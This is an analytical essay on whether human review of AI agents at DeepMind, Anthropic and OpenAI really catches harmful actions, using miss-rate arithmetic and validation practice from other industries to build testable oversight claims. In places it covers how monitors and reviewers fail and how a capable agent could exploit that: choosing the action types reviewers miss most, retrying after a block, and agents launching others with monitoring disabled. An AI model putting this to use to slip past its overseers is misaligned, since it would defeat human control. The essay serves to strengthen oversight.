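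A coding agent can cause harm without stealth or bad intentions if a reviewer misses a problem in its work. Barrett and colleagues imagine an engineer who lets an agent change the settings of an online service. The change passes its tests, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. Later, an ordinary variation in traffic brings down a cloud service that hospitals and airlines use. Stealth would help an agent that wanted to cause such an outage.

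The objection that companies will oversee AI less closely than they oversee people was a prediction about incentives, and later records give it some support. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, people reviewed a shrinking share of the changes. This evidence comes from a different company and time, so it can't show how closely DeepMind supervised Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it makes equal oversight of AI and people a poor default assumption.

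In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Barrett and colleagues consider this test a poor measure of stealth, because persuasion or time pressure could explain the results just as well. For judging oversight, however, the cause matters less than the fact that people didn't notice.

DeepMind had acknowledged many of these problems. It noted that AI agents may act faster than people, have more opportunities to cause harm and produce more code than people can review carefully, and that economic pressure might weaken oversight. It said to take its human baselines "with a pinch of salt" and limited the argument to the model's immediate successors within four months. It still concluded that the case would hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

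DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. Barrett and colleagues praise it for publishing the argument and its tests, and they attribute the gaps to the state of the field. They call the comparison with employees a plausible starting point that depends heavily on assumptions. That seems fair, since most of their objections show that DeepMind hadn't established its premise, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have got past its reviewers.

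### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of people

Anthropic relies less on the idea that AI agents get the same scrutiny as employees. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic expected highly capable models to do significant technical work with very little human oversight. People contribute to safety in several other ways.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes informal monitoring, in which employees may notice strange behaviour during their ordinary work with a model. It also covers automatic monitoring of agents' past work and of the code changes they propose.

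According to the blog rud.is (2026), the Anthropic staff who investigate what the monitors find are AI control researchers, who specialise in keeping AI systems safe even if the systems have bad goals. They see only the small share of flagged transcripts left after automated filtering and summarising.

People can also decide whether something risky may start. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused some of the environments in which it trains unreleased models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that most of this training resumed with a new automated classifier, but that some high-risk environments would stay paused until a manual review. These reviewers have an advantage over someone watching a running agent, because the environment stays paused while they work.

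OpenAI also uses AI monitors to examine its internal coding agents and escalate suspicious cases to people. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the company reports monitoring only "most" deployment settings.

### Which parts the companies tested

Apollo Research has tested two monitors, Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's equivalent for its Codex coding agent. It planted failures of varying severity in real records of agents' work and measured how many the monitors missed. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, say that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what monitors flag.

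The evidence for this is strongest for Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues quote its August 2026 risk report, which says the company "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". That wording is consistent with small tests but not with a thorough one. OpenAI listed reliability standards for human reviewers as future work, which suggests that it had no established way to judge them, though it may have run an unpublished trial. Apollo itself tests monitors, so it is well placed to know what such tests cover, but it may benefit from demand for more testing.

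Anthropic's experiment with planted commands doesn't fill this gap, because its testers were approving prompts while doing other work. Researchers who open a flagged transcript already know that a monitor found it suspicious, and can spend longer on it. They would probably do much better than the testers, but no published detection rate confirms this.

The tests of monitors are incomplete too. Auto mode judges single actions before they run, while the transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read come from a separate system that examines agents' work afterwards, so results for one may not apply to the other. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview to say that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system for training. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes external testing of Anthropic's agent monitoring, done from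 inside the company, but this too was a test of software.

The share of harmful transcripts a monitor flags is only an upper limit on the share the whole process catches. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts, the filtering and summaries pass on 80% of those, and a human reviewer recognises 90% of those they receive. The process catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%. If the filter passes on only 20%, the process catches about 16%, even though the monitor and the reviewer are as accurate as before. Anthropic's statement covers both the filtering and the human review, so a high score for the reviewers would still leave the filter unmeasured.

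Pistillo and colleagues call people the last line of defence when monitors fail. This is true of an employee who happens to notice something odd, but not of someone who reads only flagged transcripts, because they never see the ones the monitor missed.

### The case for monitors first

The volume of work is the companies' most convincing reason for putting AI monitors first. After several of its agents reached real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. An initial scan selected 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

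Waiting for people also slows AI systems down. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions at the company spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing all of this waiting would make a session about five times as fast. But much of the waiting may be for instructions, in which case removing human review alone would save less time.

Monitors may also be better at the job, as the classifier was in Anthropic's experiment. A monitor can read every transcript within minutes, so the few available experts can investigate the strangest cases. These are good reasons to have AI review transcripts first, but they don't show that the people who review them afterwards are effective.

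An automated check also protects only the activity it covers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article from The Next Web, reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report, where it also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

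Monitors can share blind spots with the agents they watch, and agents can sometimes avoid monitoring altogether. Pistillo and colleagues cite cases in which OpenAI's agents launched other agents with monitoring disabled. The Office of Rep. Casar told Anthropic that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents in its security tests.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents again. This is weak evidence that it would have found others, because finding four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, and the searchers already knew what those four looked like. An earlier search had missed a set of transcripts from agents with internet access, which included one of the four incidents. Anthropic discovered this only while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

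## What would justify a claim of meaningful human oversight

DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all count on people to catch some of what their AI systems do wrong, but none of them has published the share of harmful actions that those people would stop. Without that figure, "a human reviews the output" could describe someone who approves everything. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It calls for organisations to test whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection they need.

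### Making the claim testable

A testable claim names the reviewers, the harmful actions, the volume of work, the time limit and the miss rate that the organisation will tolerate. Take an invented company whose AI agents maintain the software of an online shop. The software holds every deletion or export of customer data for ten minutes before carrying it out, and an AI monitor flags the suspicious ones. The company could claim:

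> Two on-duty engineers from a rota of 12, working with the monitor, stop at least 95% of agent actions that would wrongly delete or expose customer data. They do so within ten minutes, while handling up to 20 flagged actions an hour.

A test could now prove the company's claim false, for example by finding that the engineers stopped only 80% of such actions at 20 flags an hour. Finding that they stopped 97% at five flags an hour wouldn't be enough to support the claim.

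The company also has to justify tolerating a 5% miss rate. It might expect its agents to attempt about 20 such actions a year and be able to accept one getting through. If they attempted 200, ten would get through at the same miss rate, so the company has to track how often they try. DeepMind specified almost none of this when it assumed that ordinary oversight would stop all but the most skilled saboteurs.

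### Matching evidence to each part

The claim combines five smaller ones, and each can fail while the others hold.

| Part | What has to be true | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence that may take its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Harmful actions reach an engineer | Test actions planted everywhere the agents work, including places with no monitor | The monitor's score on the actions it examined |
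| Recognition | The engineer sees that the action is harmful | Detection and false alarm rates on seeded errors and on the agents' own past mistakes | Approval rates or training certificates |
| Authority | The engineer can stop it and is willing to | Drills, and records of objections that the company upheld | A job description |
| Timely intervention | The stop takes effect within ten minutes | Timed drills at the busiest hour and on the night shift | The median time to open a flag |
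| Stability | The other four parts stay true | Repeated tests, including after changes of model, monitor or staff | One good result at launch |

Ghanem suggests similar checks, such as measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch without AI help and how long they take to halt the system in a drill. Ghanem would also look at reporting lines, because a reviewer who works for the team that built the agent may be reluctant to stop it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend checking past cases to see whether reviewers were able to change the outcome.

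Safety engineers in the chemical industry divide the job in much the same way. INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, evaluates a "human safety barrier" by its detection, diagnosis and action. If an inspector finds a dangerously thin pipe, the safety action is shutting down the installation, not replacing the pipe later. By the same standard, an engineer who files a bug report about an agent's deletion request hasn't intervened.

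### How many harmful actions get through

Suppose the company tests each part and finds that the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, the engineers recognise 80% of those as harmful, and they stop 90% of the recognised actions in time. The last figure reflects both the engineers' authority to stop an action and their speed. The table shows what happens to 1,000 harmful actions.

| Outcome | Number |
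|---|---|
| The monitor never flags the action | 100 |
| An engineer looks at it and thinks it is harmless | 180 |
| An engineer recognises it but doesn't stop it in time | 72 |
| **An engineer stops it in time** | **648** |

The company stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of attempts, and the other 35% get through. At 20 attempts a year, that is about seven incidents, but the company said it could accept only one.

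Better engineers alone couldn't justify the claim. If they recognised every flagged action, the company would still stop only 81%, and if they were also never late, it would stop 90%. The company can't stop more actions than the monitor flags, so it could have known before testing any engineers that it wouldn't reach 95%.

Adding a second engineer to check each flag would help less than if the two made independent mistakes, in which case they would both miss only 4% of flagged harmful actions. Colleagues have similar training and read the same screen, so they may make the same mistakes. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) describes how an older method for predicting human error adjusts for this with five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. At the "high" level, the second engineer would miss 60% of what the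 first missed, so the pair would miss 12%.

### When the monitor and the reviewers miss the same cases

The effect of shared blind spots depends on how the company arranges the two layers. Suppose the engineers would recognise 80% of harmful actions if they saw every one, but only 20% of those the monitor misses, because the same actions are hard for both to recognise.

In the arrangement above, engineers see only the actions the monitor flags. Of the 200 actions in 1,000 that they would miss, the monitor does not flag 80, so they recognise 780 of the 900 flagged actions, or 87%. The company then stops 70%, slightly more than if the monitor's and engineers' mistakes were unrelated. This design depends on the engineers' recognition rate for flagged actions, and testing them on a general mix of actions would give the wrong rate.

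Now suppose the monitor blocks actions by itself and the engineers check whatever it lets through. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 2% of harmful actions (0.1 × 0.2). In fact, the engineers recognise only 20 of the 100 actions that the monitor lets through, so both miss 8%, which is four times as many. Ghanem uses a formula for an AI that writes flawed code and a checker who overlooks the flaw, and it works the same way for two checkers:

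share that both miss = monitor's miss rate × reviewers' miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail on the same actions. It is 0.06 in this example and would be zero if their failures were unrelated. The share of actions that both miss is four times what it would be if their mistakes were independent.

A ratio near 1 isn't necessarily good news. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the ratio was 1.1, but it couldn't have been higher than about 1.16. The testers missed nearly all the commands, so their miss rate couldn't be much higher on the ones the classifier also missed.

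Ghanem also predicts that reviewers will share more of a machine's mistakes if they see its verdict before forming their own. In the heart-sound trial, however, people who judged first did worse once the AI had failed completely, which is a reason to test this hypothesis before redesigning the screen.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The estimates of 90%, 80% and 90% probably rest on very different amounts of data. Planting actions for a monitor takes little effort, so the company might use 1,000 of them, enough to estimate the monitor's 90% to within about two percentage points. Tests of engineers take up a lot of their time. If the company tests them on 50 flagged actions, the 80% means that they recognise 40, and the second 90% means that they stop 36 of those 40 in time.

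Stopping 36 of 50 is a rate of 72%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 83%. Multiplying by the monitor's 90% gives an overall range of roughly 52% to 74%, so between a quarter and a half of harmful actions get through. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small size of the human test.

A cautious company could instead multiply the lowest plausible values of the three figures (88%, 67% and 77%), which gives 45%. This is pessimistic, since all three are unlikely to be that low at once, but an outsider can easily check it, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about how the errors in the three estimates are related.

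These ranges don't account for the possibility that the planted actions were too easy. If they were, more tests of the same kind would narrow the range around the wrong number.

### Apollo's two measures

Pistillo and colleagues propose two measures of human review at AI companies. They want the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to develop these measures into a reporting standard.

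The first is end-to-end detection. Testers plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all the agents' activity and measure the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. This avoids multiplying separate estimates, because a gap in coverage or a shared blind spot shows up as a missed flaw. Supporting the shop's 95% claim this way would take about 60 planted flaws with no misses, by the 3/n rule for seeded errors.

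Testers may learn little about human oversight if they record only the overall miss rate. A company whose monitor blocks 95% of planted flaws would have a miss rate of 5% even if its reviewers caught nothing. Testers should therefore record which layer caught each flaw. They could also send some flaws straight to the reviewers, as if the monitor had flagged them, to get enough data on how well reviewers catch flaws.

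The second measure is the time to review and mitigate, the total time from an agent's action to the remedy. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies separately report any flags that AI agents resolve without a person. They also suggest that governments treat a sudden increase in the total time as a warning, since it could mean that an incident has overwhelmed the reviewers.

Either measure alone can be misleading. Reviewers can shorten their response times by dismissing flags unread, and a company can report that people identified a flaw even if the agent carried on for hours afterwards. Counting a planted flaw as caught only if someone stopped the agent within the time limit would fix both problems. This also fits the shop's claim better than an average time, because an engineer who stops half of the actions in one minute and the rest in 15 averages eight minutes but is too late for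 half of them.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing oversight of the most important decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model, by planting flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many the responsible people override. But companies make few such decisions. One flawed proposal a month gives 12 tests a year, and a perfect record in 12 tests is compatible with a miss rate of 22%. The tests could expose an executive who approves everything, but they couldn't show that a careful executive is reliable.

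### How regulators validate control rooms and medical devices

Other industries have long tested people and machines together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects companies to validate a new control room by putting crews through normal operation, faults and accidents in a simulator. The simulator should reproduce the displays, the delays in the data and the background noise.

The NRC says participants should be licensed operators like those who will run the plant, not trainers or engineers. The company should exclude anyone from the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations and any crew chosen for good performance. It should also consider the smallest crew that could be on shift. Participants get the usual training but don't rehearse the test scenarios.

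For each measure, the company states what result is acceptable and why, and whether the measure decides if the design passes or only helps explain a failure. The company must fix problems revealed by the pass/fail measures before the NRC's reviewers accept the design. In tests of AI oversight, workload ratings and awareness scores could help explain failures.

The NRC also asks for a margin of error, because real performance may vary more than performance in the test. It asks for a written account of the test's limits too, and gives the example that a simulation may lack conflicts between productivity and safety. This could be the most important limit for AI companies. An engineer who pauses an agent the night before a product launch may lose some goodwill, which isn't at risk in a drill. In an older report on operators' simulator exams, the NRC warned readers not to draw direct inferences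 about how operators would perform in real accidents.

Makers of medical devices run smaller tests, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its expectations for them in 2016. Participants should represent the real users, perform every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and use the final design under realistic conditions. They shouldn't think aloud, because people don't do that at work. The manufacturer's employees generally shouldn't take part, and some time should pass between training and testing, because people forget what they learn.

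If users make mistakes on critical tasks, the FDA also requires the manufacturer to provide data showing that any added training or improved instructions reduce the risk. An AI company that responds to a low detection rate with a course on automation bias should have to meet the same standard. The FDA updated its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency's expectations for validation testing haven't fundamentally changed.

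The guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. This is enough to find common design problems, because a mistake that 10% of users make would appear at least once in about 79% of such tests. But it is far too few to establish a low miss rate, because even if all 15 participants do a task correctly, the true failure rate could still be 18%. The shop could use 15 engineers to find out whether the approval screen hides something important, but it would need many more tests to support its 95% figure.

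The biggest difference is how long the results stay valid. A nuclear control room may keep the same design for many years, while an AI company may replace the agent, the monitor or the reviewers' screen within months. The company can copy the nuclear industry's procedure but can't expect one validation to last as long.

### Borrowing an error rate from industry

Testing people is expensive, so the shop might prefer to use a published figure. Guidance for hazardous plants from the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly to one demand in ten. A failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Using those figures, the shop could claim that its engineers stop 90% or even 99% of the harmful actions that the monitor flags.

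The comparison is much too generous, because the HSE's figures describe an operator whose alarm indicates that something is wrong. For safety-related alarms, the guidance calls for a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. A person reviewing an AI agent must first decide whether anything is wrong, and most flags may be false. The testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands, and people checking a web agent's finished answers missed 46% of the wrong ones.

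The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, adjusts the figure for working conditions. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985. An analyst picks one of nine general types of task, each with a basic probability of error, and then decides which of a list of conditions apply and how strongly. Each condition multiplies the probability by:

(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion that applies + 1

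*Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) gives the maximum factor by which each condition multiplies the probability of human error: about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure, 4 for distraction and 1.4 for boredom.

Suppose the shop's analyst starts with a basic error probability of 2% and judges that 40% of the maximum time pressure and 50% of the maximum distraction apply. The multipliers are 5 and 2.5, so the estimate is 25%. A colleague who judges time pressure to be 10% of the maximum and distraction 25% gets multipliers of 2 and 1.75 and an estimate of 7%. Both analysts followed the method without observing an engineer review anything.

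HEART has a substantial evidence base. Bell and Williams screened about 25,000 papers and other sources and found 180 papers that met their standards. They left 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged, revised six and added two, including distraction. Williams invented the method, so this wasn't an independent review, but Bell and Williams acknowledge gaps in the evidence. These include a lack of data to quantify the effect of tasks that have little meaning for the person doing them, a description that fits approving routine prompts well.

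Regulators are wary of such estimates. The NRC notes that methods for predicting human error make different assumptions and often produce different results. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* warns that methods like HEART need experts to apply them and are subject to user error. In a presentation from its laboratory, HSE (2016) complained of optimistic claims about safety, "especially for human reliability", and cautioned that even past performance data may not be enough.

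HEART could still help the company decide what to change first. Its multipliers suggest that time pressure is a bigger concern than boredom, though the company should test its own engineers to find out. If the HEART estimate is 7% and the engineers miss 20% in the test, the company should use the 20%.

### Defeaters and possible replies

Even a well-tested claim has defeaters, and more testing can't answer all of them.

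**The error may be beyond the reviewer's understanding.** An agent that is better at cryptography than the engineers could introduce a flaw that none of them would recognise, however long they looked. The company can partly test for this by having someone plant subtle flaws, since that person knows the flaws are there even if the reviewers can't see them, but such tests include only flaws that somebody thought of.

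Part of the answer is to check for that kind of error without relying on human judgment. Ghanem recommends tools such as program analysers and mathematical proofs, which don't reason the way the AI does. These tools can only check whether the code meets its specification, so a person still has to decide whether the specification is right. Where no such tool exists, the company should exclude this kind of work from its claim or keep the agent from doing it.

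**The AI may adapt to its reviewers.** An average detection rate holds only if the mix of harmful actions stays fixed. Suppose the shop stops 90% of mass deletions but only 20% of small changes to access settings. An agent that wanted to cause harm and had noticed the difference would make the small changes, so the relevant rate would be 20%.

Repeated attempts help the agent as well. If the company has a 65% chance of stopping each independent attempt, it has only a 27% chance of stopping three in a row. Pistillo and colleagues point out that monitors that block actions generally block only one at a time, so the agent can look for a way around the block. Pausing the agent after its first serious attempt would prevent later attempts, but the first would still succeed 35% of the time.

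The company can reply by hiring testers who know the reviewers' weaknesses, rewarding them for getting harmful actions through, and basing its claim on the category where the reviewers do worst. It should also hide the reviewers' decisions from the agents where it can and change the planted errors regularly. These measures make the claim more credible, but a capable AI might still find a weakness that the testers missed.

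**The models or the staff may have changed.** The company can give its evidence an expiry date and list the events that make it expire sooner, such as a new model or a volume above 20 flags an hour. It could then run a short test after each change. With 60 planted actions, it would usually notice a fall in the engineers' recognition rate from 80% to 60% but miss a fall to 75%. Small declines could therefore add up unnoticed over several updates unless the company also compares each result with the original one.

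**The tests may be easier than reality.** Clinical laboratories produced unacceptable results about four times as often when they didn't know that blood samples were tests. If the miss rate of the shop's engineers also quadrupled outside the test, they would miss 80% of flagged harmful actions, and the company would stop only 16% of all harmful actions. Nobody knows how large this difference is for people who review AI agents.

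Real errors are also much rarer than planted ones. At 20 flags an hour around the clock, the engineers would see about 175,000 flags a year. If the agents attempted 20 harmful actions and the monitor flagged 18, only about one flag in 10,000 would be justified. Planting another 300 a year would make harmful actions nearly 18 times as common among the flags, which may keep the engineers more alert.

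The company can deal with this by always keeping planted errors in the queue, so that the measured rate applies to the conditions the engineers normally work in. It should also have experts recheck a random sample of the agents' actions that the engineers approved. If the experts find that the engineers miss a larger share of real errors than of planted ones, the company should use the higher miss rate.

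### When human review deserves no credit

INERIS gives a confidence level of zero to any human barrier that fails at least 10% of the time, and the risk calculation ignores it. A barrier that fails between 1% and 10% of the time counts as a tenfold reduction in risk. No human barrier can count for more than a hundredfold reduction, however good the evidence.

To get a score, a barrier must also be independent of whatever caused the danger, suited to its task and considerably faster than the accident it is meant to prevent. If a tank overflows because its operator fell ill, the analyst can't count on the same operator to stop the overflow. A reviewer who sees only a summary written by the agent under review has a similar problem, because the fault that made the agent act badly may also have made the summary wrong.

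Watching an agent also isn't meaningful oversight when the agent acts faster than a person can understand the action. If an agent can copy a database in 20 seconds and a competent engineer needs four minutes to understand the request, the engineer can't prevent the copying by watching. Ghanem argues that people should instead decide in advance which actions an agent may take at that speed, limit these to actions the organisation can undo, and audit a sample afterwards.

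Lack of evidence is also a reason to give human oversight no credit. According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors*, some companies in the process industries don't count human protection layers, partly because it is hard to measure the error rate at their own site. An AI company that hasn't tested its reviewers also lacks the evidence to claim credit for them, even if they are excellent.

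The shop's engineers fail INERIS's standard because they don't stop 28% of the harmful actions that the monitor flags. Ignoring them completely may seem wasteful, since they stop the other 72%. A safety case could reasonably count 58%, the lowest plausible figure from the test, if the company has dealt with the defeaters. That figure is even further from the 95% the company claimed.

If the engineers get no credit, the company can't claim the monitor's 90% as protection, because the monitor only flags actions and a flag prevents nothing unless someone responds. The credited protection is therefore zero. The company would have to let the monitor block actions by itself, which would stop 90% of the harmful ones but also interrupt a lot of legitimate work. It might then let engineers release blocked actions that they consider harmless. The engineers would no longer have a ten-minute limit, but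 they would release the one in five harmful actions that they don't recognise, reducing the share stopped from 90% to 72%.
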